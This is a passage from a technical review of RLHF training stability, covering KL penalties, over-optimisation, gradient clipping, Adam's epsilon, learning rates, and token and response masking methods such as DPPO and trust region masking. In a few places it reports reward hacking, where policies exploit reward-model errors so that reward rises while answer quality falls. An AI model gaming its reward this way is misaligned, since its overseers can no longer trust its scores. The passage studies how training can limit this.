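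k3 probably scored well here because it behaved much like having no penalty. Near the reference model, k3 in the reward produces almost no corrective gradient, and in the LoRA runs KL grew faster with k3 than with k1. The good score therefore need not conflict with the collapse that Shah and colleagues observed when they put k3 in the reward.

The Jensen–Shannon penalty compares both the policy and the reference model with the average of the two. In the version used here, the penalty on a single token is at most 0.35 nats before multiplication by β, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the score. This bound may be part of the penalty's advantage, although the experiment did not isolate its effect.

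### Over-optimisation and ending the run

The main reason to limit the distance from the reference model is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. In the classic 2022 study of this problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a second, stronger reward model in place of human judgment. They found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping the run early, because it made the policy settle sooner but did not improve the stronger model's score at a given distance from the reference model.

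Later results partly fit this account. In the LoRA runs, Sun and colleagues plotted win rate against KL for checkpoints from many settings. Win rate rose steeply with KL, peaked at roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, and then declined. The form of the penalty still made some difference, since the Jensen–Shannon penalty led consistently after step 60.

This supports ending the whole run at a chosen distance from the reference model, or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Sun and colleagues suggest tracking the reward against the square root of KL. The reward rose almost linearly until the square root passed 0.4, which corresponds to a KL of 0.16 nats per token. Beyond that point, which they reached by training a policy to maximise its KL, the reward levelled off or fell. However, the win rate had already started to drop at about 0.12, so the reward curve bends too late to be the only warning.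 Periodic evaluation by people or independent judges is a better basis for choosing the checkpoint.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a mathematical reason for the danger. They bound the reward model's average error on the new policy's text by its root-mean-square error on its training data, multiplied by

C = √(average of (policy/reference)²), with the average taken under the reference model.

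This form assumes that the prompts have not changed and that the reference model wrote the reward model's training data. Suppose one style of response has probability 0.01 under the reference model and 0.5 under the policy, and the proportions within each style stay the same. Then C is about 5, although KL is only 1.6 nats. A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on its training data could be wrong by 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound describes the worst case, but it explains how the reward model can be badly wrong at a modest KL if the policy now often writes text that the reward model rarely saw.

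### Clipping the penalty itself

Some implementations also clip the log-ratio in the penalty to an interval from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme responses cannot dominate a batch. This clip is separate from PPO's clip on the probability ratio. Its drawback is that the penalty no longer discourages further drift once the log-ratio exceeds τ. With τ = 10, a response with a log-ratio of 20 receives the same penalty as one with a log-ratio of 10.

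Tang and colleagues bound the gap between the objective that a program estimates from a finite sample and the true one. Two parts of their bound depend on τ:

(1 + 2βτ) · α + β · average of max(|log-ratio| − τ, 0)

α = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))

Here n is the number of prompts, K is the number of responses per prompt, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The part with α is sampling noise, which shrinks with more data. The average is the bias from clipping, and more data does not remove it.

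Raising τ slightly adds noise at a rate of 2βα and removes bias at a rate of β times the share of responses outside the interval. These rates are equal when that share is 2α, regardless of β, so the rule is to clip the most extreme fraction 2α of the responses. With 1,024 prompts, one response each and 95% confidence, that is 18.5% of the batch. With 10,000 prompts and four responses each, it is 4.4%.

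These numbers are more useful for showing how τ should change with batch size than for choosing its exact value. With 35 prompts or fewer and one response each, the formula gives τ = 0, which removes the penalty entirely. The bound also covers only the error in estimating the objective for a finished policy, not the stability of training. Even so, a fixed τ makes less sense as batches grow, because the bias remains while the noise it was meant to suppress shrinks.

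### Fixed, zero and moving references

Few current programs still use adaptive control. According to Lambert, most now use a small fixed β, or no reference penalty when training on reasoning problems. Hugging Face removed the adaptive controller when it rewrote its TRL library. Another training library, open-instruct, applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

The type of reward explains much of this change. A program that checks a mathematical answer is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less over-optimisation to prevent. Lambert gives the example of OLMo-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, trained directly from its pretrained version with β = 0. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. He considers this pattern healthy, and it shows that KL can level off without a penalty. But a single run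 with no penalised counterpart can't show whether a small β would have done better.

The GLM-5 team also removed the penalty, to speed up learning, and recent recipes for the Kimi models have no reference model, which also saves memory and computation. Lambert and his co-workers did measure the trade-off for TMax, a recipe that trains models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. In these long tasks, the more pressing problem was drift between the policy that generated the text and the one in training, which a reference penalty does not address.

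None of this overturns InstructGPT's finding that β = 0 did badly with a learned reward model. Measuring KL from the original model can still be useful when the penalty is zero. Lambert cites 2026 work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which this KL, measured on the new task, almost fully predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier skills. A run without a penalty can log this KL if it keeps a copy of the original model.

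A middle course is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The policy can then keep improving after the penalty would otherwise have stopped it, but it can also move further from the original model. If each stage trains to its optimum with the same reward, each stage reweights the policy by another factor of exp(reward/β), so n stages end at the same policy as one stage with β/n.

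In the example with 10% correct answers and β = 0.5, the policy reaches 45% correct after the first stage, 86% after the second and 98% after the third. After the second stage, the logged KL from the current reference model is 0.36 nats, but the KL from the original model is 1.58 nats. If the reward is trustworthy, resetting the reference model is a reasonable way to relax the penalty in steps. With a learned reward model, resetting gradually removes the protection against over-optimisation, and a KL-based stopping rule still has to use the distance from the original model.

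Resetting the reference model more often does not turn a penalty in the reward into a trust region. With a reset before every batch, the reference model would be identical to the old policy, so every log-ratio in the reward would be zero and the penalty would disappear.

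## Limiting the gradient and the optimiser's step

Early stopping limits the number of steps, and clipping and penalties change the objective. None of them directly sets the size of a single step, which depends on the gradient and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. For example, neither the clipped objective nor a penalty on KL(old ‖ new) has any effect on the first step on each batch, but capping the gradient or lowering the learning rate can change it.

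### Two things called clipping

Gradient clipping rescales the gradient g whenever its norm exceeds a cap c:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the global norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradient entries over all weights. A gradient of (3, 4) has a norm of 5, so a cap of 1 scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient with a norm below 1 stays as it is.

PPO's ratio clipping removes individual tokens' contributions to the gradient before they are summed, so it can change the gradient's direction. Gradient clipping shrinks the summed gradient without changing its direction. It can act on the first step, but it doesn't measure how far the policy has already moved. If the policy is far outside PPO's clipping interval but the gradient is small, gradient clipping leaves the gradient unchanged.

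Because gradient clipping uses one norm for all the weights, a large gradient in one part of the model shrinks the gradient everywhere else. According to Engstrom and colleagues, OpenAI's standard PPO code caps the combined gradient norm of the policy and the value function at 0.5. If the policy's gradient has a norm of 0.3 and the value function's has a norm of 4, the cap multiplies both by about 0.125, which reduces the policy's norm to about 0.037. *AGGC* (2026) proposes separate limits for different parts of the network, set from running averages, and reports gains in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning for reasoning, in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters.

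### From a change in weights to a change in policy

In plain gradient descent, the change in the weights is the learning rate times the gradient, so a cap of c limits that change to c learning rates per step. The effect on the policy depends on which weights change. For a small change Δθ,

KL(old ‖ new) ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ · F · Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each weight and each pair of weights. To build it, one takes the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to all the weights, multiplies every pair of entries, and averages the results over tokens from the old policy. The whole expression is then half the average squared change in log-probability, which is the approximation behind the k2 estimator.

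Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, the logit of the first is 10a + 0.1b, and both tokens currently have a probability of 0.5. Raising the weight a by 0.02 raises the logit by 0.2 and produces a KL of 0.005 nats. Raising b by 0.02 produces a KL ten thousand times smaller, but a cap on the size of the weight change limits both updates equally. The KL also depends on the starting probabilities. If the first token already has a probability of 0.99, raising a by 0.02 produces a KL of only about 0.0002 nats.

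To enforce its limit, TRPO picks a direction and then chooses the step length at which this approximate KL reaches δ. The full matrix F for a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so TRPO computes products of F with individual vectors instead of forming the matrix. Each product still requires additional passes through the model. Gradient clipping adds almost no computation, but it does not use F.

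### What Adam does to the gradient's size

Most language-model training uses Adam or AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

v ← 0.999 · v + 0.001 · g²

step = −(learning rate) · m / (√v + ε)

The decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 are common, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters mainly early in a run.

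If every gradient becomes ten times larger, m and √v do too, and the step stays the same as long as ε is negligible. Adam therefore cancels any constant scale factor in the gradient, including one introduced by clipping.

If a single weight's gradient has been 0.5 for a long time, then m = 0.5, √v = 0.5 and each step equals one learning rate. Suppose one batch then produces a gradient of 40. Without a cap, m rises to 4.45 and √v to 1.36, so the step is about 3.3 learning rates. A cap of 1 reduces that gradient to 1, so m is 0.55, √v is 0.501 and the step is about 1.1 learning rates. The table compares this with plain gradient descent, in multiples of the usual step without a cap.

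| | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of 0.5, no cap | 1 | 1 |
| Spike of 40, no cap | 80 | 3.3 |
| Spike of 40, cap of 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Every gradient cut to 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Lowering the cap on the gradient norm makes steps smaller in plain gradient descent. With Adam, a cap low enough to act on every batch gives all the gradients the same norm but doesn't change the usual step size. So gradient clipping mainly protects an Adam run against outlier batches, and the learning rate sets the usual step size.

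In this example, a single gradient spike can't produce a step much larger than 3.3 learning rates, however large the spike is, because it also increases √v. Momentum, the influence of earlier gradients through m, then keeps the next 14 steps above their usual size even if their own gradients are normal. Without clipping, the weight moves about 29 learning rates over the 15 steps starting with the spike, compared with about 16 under the cap, so the policy is pushed too far. After that, the inflated √v slows learning by making the steps too small. A hundred steps after the spike, they are still only 0.38 learning rates.

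A gradient that keeps growing is worse for Adam than a single spike, because √v lags far behind m. If the gradient grows by 1% per step, the step size settles at about 4.2 times the learning rate and stays there while the growth continues. A fixed cap on the gradient stops this growth once the gradient reaches the cap.

In practice, Adam's step is often smaller than one learning rate. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, measured the cosine similarity between each new gradient and Adam's running average m, where 1 means the same direction. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, so in reinforcement learning the two were practically unrelated. If a weight's gradients are pure noise around zero, positive and negative values cancel in m, and the typical step is only about 0.23 learning rates. Consecutive steps still point in similar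 directions because each new m retains 90% of the last one.

### Two places for epsilon

The constant ε looks like a technicality, but it accounts for the difference between the two optimisers that Hugging Face compared when reproducing OpenAI's early RLHF code. The original code used the TensorFlow library's version of Adam, and the reproduction at first used PyTorch's. Written with the uncorrected average v, the two versions differ only in the denominator at step t:

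PyTorch: √v + ε · √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

TensorFlow: √v + ε

At the first step, the second term in PyTorch's denominator is about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's, and it reaches 90% of ε only after about 1,660 steps. The smaller denominator makes PyTorch's early steps larger than TensorFlow's with the same settings.

Adam's first step can differ greatly between PyTorch and TensorFlow because each weight's gradient is tiny. If a model with 774 million weights has a gradient norm of 1, the root-mean-square gradient per weight is about 0.000036. With Adam's ε set to 0.00001, a weight with that gradient first moves by 0.78 times the learning rate in PyTorch and 0.10 times in TensorFlow. Adam also does not fully divide out the gradient's scale here, because ε is not negligible relative to such small gradients.

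Hugging Face also tested a third optimiser, which used TensorFlow's ε in PyTorch. The table shows its results alongside the earlier readings for the other two.

| Reading | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Clip fraction | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

In the third column, changing the formula alone brought PyTorch's readings back almost to the original values, so other differences between the libraries can't explain much of the gap. PPO's clip range was the same in all three cases.

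The choice between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's Adam made little difference to the final performance of GPT-2, but with the much larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced bigger spikes in reward and in KL from the reference model. A possible reason is that, for the same gradient norm, a larger model has smaller gradients per weight. At a gradient norm of 1, PyTorch's first step would be about 4 times as large as TensorFlow's for a model with 124 million weights, and about 10 times as large for one with 1.5 billion. Anyone moving a learning rate from one library to the other should therefore check the value of ε and the formula it goes into.

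### Warm-up, annealing and measured KL

For small updates, KL grows with the square of the step size, so halving the learning rate cuts an iteration's KL to about a quarter. A learning-rate schedule therefore changes the KL of a typical update by a larger factor than it changes the learning rate.

Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually over the first steps of a run. It is useful with Adam because the first step changes every weight by about one learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small (if ε is negligible). That step is based on a single batch, which isn't enough to distinguish a reliable gradient from noise. Starting at a tenth of the full rate reduces the first step's KL to about a hundredth. Hugging Face did not test warm-up, but its results with GPT-2 XL support it indirectly by showing that overly large early steps can disturb a whole run.

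Annealing lowers the learning rate later in the run. OpenAI's early RLHF code reduced the policy's learning rate to zero. Schulman and colleagues reduced both the learning rate and the clip range linearly to zero in their Atari experiments. Engstrom and colleagues ran a better test, training simulated robots with all 16 combinations of four implementation choices, including annealing, and picking the best learning rate for each. Annealing was among the three choices needed for the highest rewards. It may also explain why the KL per update fell in the second half of their standard PPO runs but kept rising in the stripped version. They lacked the computing power to include gradient clipping in the test.

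A fixed schedule can't react if updates become too large or too small. For one of its baselines, an ordinary policy-gradient method, the PPO paper instead adjusted Adam's learning rate after each batch, based on the KL between the original and the updated policy. The rule, similar to the one for the adaptive penalty, lowered the learning rate if KL was too high and raised it if KL was too low. Schulman and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate by KL when they used PPO itself to train simulated humanoids to run.

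Halving and doubling the learning rate can make it alternate between two values, as with the penalty coefficient. A smaller factor avoids this. With a target of 0.01 nats, dividing the rate by 1.5 would reduce a KL of 0.02 to about 0.009, inside the tolerated range.

This rule works even in a run with one gradient step per batch, though the program then needs an extra forward pass after the step to measure KL. The rule also corrects the learning rate only for the next batch and doesn't undo the oversized update. PPO beat the baseline that used the KL-driven learning rate on almost all of the robot tasks, but the two methods differed in more than their learning rates, so the result is little evidence about the rule itself.

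### Gradient caps in language-model runs

A gradient norm cap of 1 is a common default, but it may almost never take effect. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a model for mathematics and programming, most gradient norms were between 0.05 and 0.08. A batch would have needed a gradient norm more than ten times the usual size to reach a cap of 1.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained across many separate sites, recommends much lower caps, from 0.05 to 0.1. In larger models, gradient norms and the share of clipped tokens rose steadily during training, and a later rise in entropy usually preceded a complete collapse. The lower caps made training more stable without slowing it much. Adam may explain why training slowed so little, because a cap that acts on most batches barely changes Adam's usual step. Such a cap would also stop growing gradients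 from producing ever larger steps. The recommendation is based on practical experience, not a controlled comparison of caps.

The right gradient-norm cap also depends on how the program averages the loss. Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes several methods, including dividing each response's summed loss by its own length or by a fixed maximum length. For responses of 500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the second method makes the gradient eight times smaller, so the same cap is eight times looser, although Adam's usual step hardly changes. It is safer to set the cap from the norms that a run logs, for instance at a few times the typical value if the aim is to catch outliers.

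Large gradients often come from tokens with negative advantages, according to *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026). For a sampled token with new probability p, the size of the gradient with respect to its own logit is

|advantage| · p · (1 − p) / old probability

If the old probability is 0.9 and the advantage is −1, the gradient with respect to the token's logit has a magnitude of 0.10 at the start of the iteration. It more than doubles, to 0.22, by the time the token's probability has fallen to 0.72, where a clip range of 0.2 removes it. With a positive advantage, the gradient would shrink as the probability rose from 0.9. In one of the paper's PPO runs on mathematics problems, the gradient norm was fairly stable for about 6,000 steps and then began to oscillate. Entropy surged, the probabilities of sampled tokens dropped sharply, and accuracy fell.

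The paper replaces PPO's loss with one that pulls the policy towards a fixed target for each token, so the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches the target. This gave stable gradient norms and better scores on most of its benchmarks. The paper doesn't show whether a tighter gradient cap would have fixed PPO's problems.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) combines the two kinds of clipping. It divides the whole gradient by the norm of the part that ratio clipping removed, which reduces the influence of minibatches with many extreme ratios. The paper tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions, with advantages computed from groups of responses. Training was unstable and KL had large spikes until the rescaling was added, which kept training stable and KL near zero.

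### Learning rates and other optimisers

The evidence on the learning rate is stronger. Lambert gives 0.000001 to 0.000005 as a typical range for PPO on language models. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested rates within and above that range on models with 0.5 billion parameters. The models learned to complete simulated household tasks through text commands, with a reward for success at the end. Only AdamW's learning rate changed, while ratio clipping, the KL penalty, gradient clipping and warm-up stayed the same.

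With one training method, a learning rate of 0.000003 was competitive with 0.000001 but less consistent, and nearly all success was lost at 0.000005 and above. With another, 0.000001 did best on average and 0.00001 failed. A fivefold increase was enough to ruin training even with every other control in place. The team did not vary the clip range or penalty, and changing either could shift the exact boundary.

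The same experiments compared AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that gives a weight matrix's update roughly equal strength in all its directions. At its higher learning rate, Muon raised success late in training from 29% to 55% with one of the methods. Its updates to the main weight matrices were also 3.53 times as large as AdamW's by root mean square. When Ruan and colleagues scaled Muon's updates down to AdamW's size, the gain in late success disappeared. On a 3-billion-parameter model, tripling AdamW's learning rate nearly closed the gap in average success over the run (0.853 against 0.856 for Muon). Researchers who compare optimisers without matching or tuning the step size can therefore easily mistake the effect of a larger step for an effect of the optimiser.

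Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with group-based advantages averaged 70.0% across six benchmarks with plain gradient descent and 69.5% with AdamW. With PPO, the two optimisers also scored about the same on that model, although AdamW measurably changed 12% of the weights and plain gradient descent only 0.08%. This fits the point that a change in weights is a poor measure of a change in behaviour, but the study compared scores, and equal scores don't imply equal KL. Plain gradient descent would also make the gradient cap far more important, since nothing else in the optimiser would reduce an outlier.

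Lowering the learning rate may help even when instability seems to have another cause. *Beyond Precision* (2026) examined a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps, just as the mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities began to grow. The paper treats this as partly an optimisation problem, since a smaller step reduces the effect of noise and bias in the gradient. It tested a constant rate ten times lower, 0.0000001 instead of 0.000001. Such a low rate slows progress early in the run, when training is still stable, so the paper argues for a schedule that lowers the rate later.

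Evidence from RLHF is limited. Hugging Face's comparison of Adam versions used a learned reward model, but it covered only small models and mainly the start of training. The studies of learning rates and optimisers used tasks with checkable outcomes, where a larger step carries less risk of exploiting errors in a reward model. A direct test would train the same model against a learned reward at several gradient caps and learning rates, and log the KL divergence from the old policy after every iteration.

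## Dropping tokens, sequences or batches that have moved too far

A gradient cap or a lower learning rate shrinks the contribution of every token, including those whose probabilities have barely changed. Training programs can instead drop only the tokens, responses or minibatches on which the policy has moved too far. Dropping them does not undo a step that the optimiser has already taken and, like clipping, has no effect on the first step of an iteration if the sampler and trainer assign the same probabilities.

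### Skipping a minibatch

The older PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library computes the mean probability ratio of each minibatch. If the mean exceeds `ratio_threshold` (10 by default), the trainer multiplies the minibatch's loss by zero.

Only a badly broken update exceeds this threshold. If all but one of the 1,000 tokens in a minibatch have a ratio of 1, the remaining token's ratio would have to be above 9,001. A mean ratio of 2 is a sign of serious trouble according to Hugging Face's own guide, but it does not trigger the rule. A fall in probability does not trigger it either. If every token in the minibatch became a hundred times less likely, the mean ratio would be 0.01 and training would continue.

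With Adam, the weights keep moving even when the loss is zero, because a gradient of zero only shrinks m, the running average of past gradients, by 10%. The next step therefore continues in the direction of the earlier gradients. If those gradients caused the problem, the policy keeps moving the wrong way for several more steps. A stricter version of the rule would also skip the optimiser's step.

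### Changing the limits on a token's ratio

PPO's ordinary clip leaves the gradient unlimited when a token has a negative advantage and a very large ratio. Dual clipping, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020 for an agent that played the mobile game Honor of Kings, closes this gap. For tokens with a negative advantage, it replaces the clipped objective with

max(clipped objective, c · advantage)

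where c is a constant above 1, often 3. If a token has an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 10, its ordinary objective is −10. Dual clipping raises this to −3, which is a constant, so the token's gradient becomes zero.

To avoid a very large gradient, dual clipping gives up a useful correction, because the gradient would have lowered the token's probability again.

This is a good trade when the ratio itself is wrong. Li and colleagues describe how that happens in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference between the sampler and trainer can select different sub-networks and change a token's probability from, say, 0.001 to 0.9. The ratio is then 900, and with an advantage of −1, the gradient on the token's own logit has a size of 90 instead of about 1. (Li and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way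 round, which would give a ratio of about 0.001 and no gradient after clipping.)

Another common change is to make the clip range asymmetric. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe for reasoning models, uses a method known as Clip-Higher, which keeps the lower limit at 0.8 but raises the upper one to 1.28. This is meant to keep the policy's output varied by letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow faster. The effect on rare tokens is modest because the limit on a token's new probability is still proportional to its old one. A token whose probability rises by the largest allowed factor at every iteration needs 19 iterations to go from 0.0001 to 0.01, instead of 26 with an upper limit of 1.2.

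In the earlier rare-token experiment by Qi and colleagues, removing only the upper limit brought no significant gain, which suggests that Clip-Higher loosens the less important limit.

Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that clipping removed most often while training a 4-billion-parameter model. The lists include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which they consider essential for reasoning. But "the" and the comma are also near the top. Common tokens will appear in any ranking by raw count, so the lists would be stronger evidence if they gave the share of each token's occurrences that clipping removed.

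### Masks triggered by a divergence

In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues triggered clipping with a test on the KL divergence between the old and new policies instead of a test on the ratio. Their extended 2020 version combined this trigger with a rollback that pushes the divergence back down. The exact KL is easy to compute for the Gaussian policies of simulated robots, but computing it for a language model takes far more memory.

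Divergence PPO (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, adapts the idea to language models. It sets a token's gradient to zero if both of these conditions hold:

- The divergence D between the old and new next-token distributions exceeds a threshold δ.
- The token's gradient would move its ratio further from 1, because the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1, or the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1.

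All other tokens contribute their ordinary gradient. With |ratio − 1| in place of D, the rule would be the same as PPO's clip.

To avoid storing full distributions, DPPO approximates D. The binary approximation treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token a and everything else:

TV = |old(a) − new(a)|

KL = old(a) · log(old(a)/new(a)) + (1 − old(a)) · log((1 − old(a))/(1 − new(a)))

The top-K approximation keeps the K tokens that were most likely under the old policy, adds the sampled token if it is not among them, and merges the rest into a single outcome called "other". With i running over the kept tokens and "other":

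TV = ½ · Σ |old(i) − new(i)|

KL = Σ old(i) · log(old(i)/new(i))

Neither approximation ever exceeds the true divergence, because merging tokens can only hide movement between them. The binary estimate can be far too low. Suppose ten tokens each have probability 0.1, and an update raises five of them to 0.15 and lowers the other five to 0.05. The true TV is 0.25, but the binary estimate is 0.05 whichever token the old policy sampled. A top-K estimate with K = 10 gives 0.25.

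Qi and colleagues used K = 20, the most their text-generation program could return. In one RLHF run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so grouping the remaining tokens as "other" could miss little movement. For the earlier batch of 1,024 responses of 4,096 tokens, storing 20 probabilities and token IDs per position takes about 0.7 gigabytes, compared with 840 gigabytes for the full distributions. The binary version needs only the log-probabilities that PPO already stores. The two versions performed about equally well in mathematics training, so it makes sense to start with the binary one.

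The table shows the range in which a sampled token keeps its gradient in the favoured direction. PPO's limits here are ratios of 0.8 and 1.28, and DPPO's thresholds are 0.2 for TV and 0.05 for KL, as in most of the larger runs.

| Old probability | PPO | DPPO, binary TV | DPPO, binary KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to 0.99998 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
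| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.0128 | 0 to 0.21 | 0.00003 to 0.08 |

A TV threshold of 0.2 lets the ratio move by 0.2 divided by the old probability. This limit is always at least 0.2, so the TV version never stops a falling token sooner than PPO does. It even allows the fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues use as their example of a dangerous update. Its advantage over ratio clipping in those runs must come almost entirely from looser limits on less likely tokens. The KL version also tightens the limits on dominant tokens.

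### How Divergence PPO performed

The main baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped loss but estimates advantages from groups of responses instead of using a value network. The experiments therefore compare two masks and do not show how DPPO would perform against PPO with a value network.

The largest tests used Qwen models with 8 or 30 billion parameters, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five set-ups. One set-up used LoRA, and another used router replay, which makes the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. The baselines were CISPO, which caps the ratio that multiplies each token's gradient without dropping any tokens, and GRPO with Clip-Higher.

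DPPO learned faster and reached better final results in all five set-ups. GRPO collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter model already trained for reasoning, and CISPO without router replay collapsed on the base version of that model. DPPO without router replay also beat both baselines with router replay. The learning curves don't show how much results vary between random seeds, so the consistency across set-ups is more convincing than any single comparison.

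DPPO was also less sensitive to its threshold. TV thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 gave similar results, as did KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15. Every DPPO setting beat every GRPO setting in that test.

All methods in the larger runs used a cap of 5 on the ratio that multiplies a gradient. This cap probably matters more for DPPO, which keeps gradients from rare tokens whose ratios can reach 100. However, DPPO was also stable without the cap in the smaller test on 1,460 problems.

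Qi and colleagues also ran RLHF experiments, using Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with AI-generated ratings, and Qwen3-4B on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. On both models, DPPO with binary TV raised the reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final level.

A higher reward does not necessarily mean better answers, so they also used AlpacaEval 2.0 to test a version of Qwen3-4B trained on UltraFeedback. The benchmark uses a language model to judge a model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

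| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

DPPO leads GRPO by 7.7 points on raw win rate but by only 3.9 after correcting for length. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so sampling error alone is roughly 1.4 points per win rate, and the comparison covers one training run per method.

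The win rates come from step 150, when DPPO had a reward of 51.3 and GRPO had 36.7. DPPO had raised the reward much further by then, since GRPO had reached only 45.2 by step 450. A comparison at equal reward, or at equal distance from the reference model, would better separate the quality of the updates from their speed.

Qi and colleagues chose step 150 because later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval even though their reward was higher. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. DPPO does not prevent reward hacking and can bring it on sooner by speeding up training.

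### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues argue that masking single tokens isn't enough. Their bounds on the surrogate's error depend on the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any context. Setting a token's gradient to zero changes the loss but not the policies, so the largest divergence stays the same. The error also accumulates along a response, so they conclude that one token outside the trust region makes the whole response unreliable.

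Trust region masking (TRM) computes the exact KL at every position before each gradient step and drops every response in which the KL at any position exceeds a threshold. It then divides the summed gradient by the original number of responses, so that dropping some does not increase the weight of the rest.

But the same objection applies to TRM, as Li and colleagues concede, since dropping responses doesn't change the policies either. The bound holds only if the divergence is below the threshold in every context the old policy can reach, and in that case the mask removes nothing. They therefore recommend using the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic, and suggest keeping it above 70%.

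The earlier caveat example shows how much error each kind of mask leaves. The old policy adds a caveat to each of two sentences with probability 0.5, and the reward is 1 for one caveat, 0 for two and −1 for none. Suppose the new policy adds a caveat to the first sentence with probability 0.6. It then adds one to the second sentence with probability 0.9 if the first has a caveat and 0.6 if it doesn't.

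Under the new policy, responses that start with a caveat get an average reward of 0.1 and the others get 0.2, so the first caveat should become less likely. In the old batch, the averages are 0.5 and 0, which suggest it should become more likely. The table gives the average gradient on the logit for a caveat in the first sentence, using advantages relative to the old average reward and a mask threshold of 0.2 in TV.

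| Method | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Correct gradient for the new policy | −0.024 |
| Drop only tokens that moved too far | 0.12 |
| Drop responses that contain such a token | 0.06 |
| Weight each response by the product of its ratios | −0.024 |

Li and colleagues are right about token masks in this example. The first token has moved by only 0.1, so the mask keeps its gradient, even though what happens later in the response makes that gradient wrong. Dropping whole responses halves the gradient but leaves its sign wrong, because it removes every response that starts with a caveat and the remaining responses are not representative. Weighting by the product of the ratios corrects the gradient exactly, but over hundreds of tokens the product usually varies far too much to be useful.

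Li and colleagues also derive a guarantee that doesn't require a small divergence in every context. The guaranteed gain is the predicted gain minus the share of rejected responses, the TV between the two policies' distributions over whole responses, and a further error term. With rewards between 0 and 1, rejecting 30% of the responses would subtract at least 0.3, which is more than most single updates could gain.

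In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, TRM kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 nats on the largest KL in a response or 0.001 on the average. Each limit failed alone when doubled, but the two doubled limits together kept training stable. The limit on the maximum catches single outliers, and the limit on the average catches small changes that add up.

In the same experiments, training was less stable with PPO's ratio clip than with no clip. This is weak evidence against token masks in general, because Li and colleagues did not include a divergence-based mask. DPPO also drops single tokens, and it trained stably on similar models and problems. In the 1,460-problem test, a mask that affected at most 0.5% of tokens was enough to prevent collapse, so a token mask can evidently stabilise training without restoring a guarantee.

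TRM discards more data as responses get longer, because each token is another chance to exceed the limit. If every token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, TRM keeps 95% of 500-token responses, but only 66% at 4,096 tokens and 19% at 16,384. The model then learns mostly from short responses. Li and colleagues try to reduce this bias with versions of TRM that adjust for length.

The exact test also needs the old policy's full distributions. When these aren't available, Li and colleagues recommend k2 for the largest value in a response, because it is equally sensitive to very large and very small ratios, and k3 for the average. The k2 test differs considerably from the exact one. With a limit of 0.05, it rejects any response with even one ratio outside 0.73 to 1.37, however rare the token. If one token in 200 on average has a ratio outside that range, only about 8% of 500-token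 responses pass.

### One ratio per response

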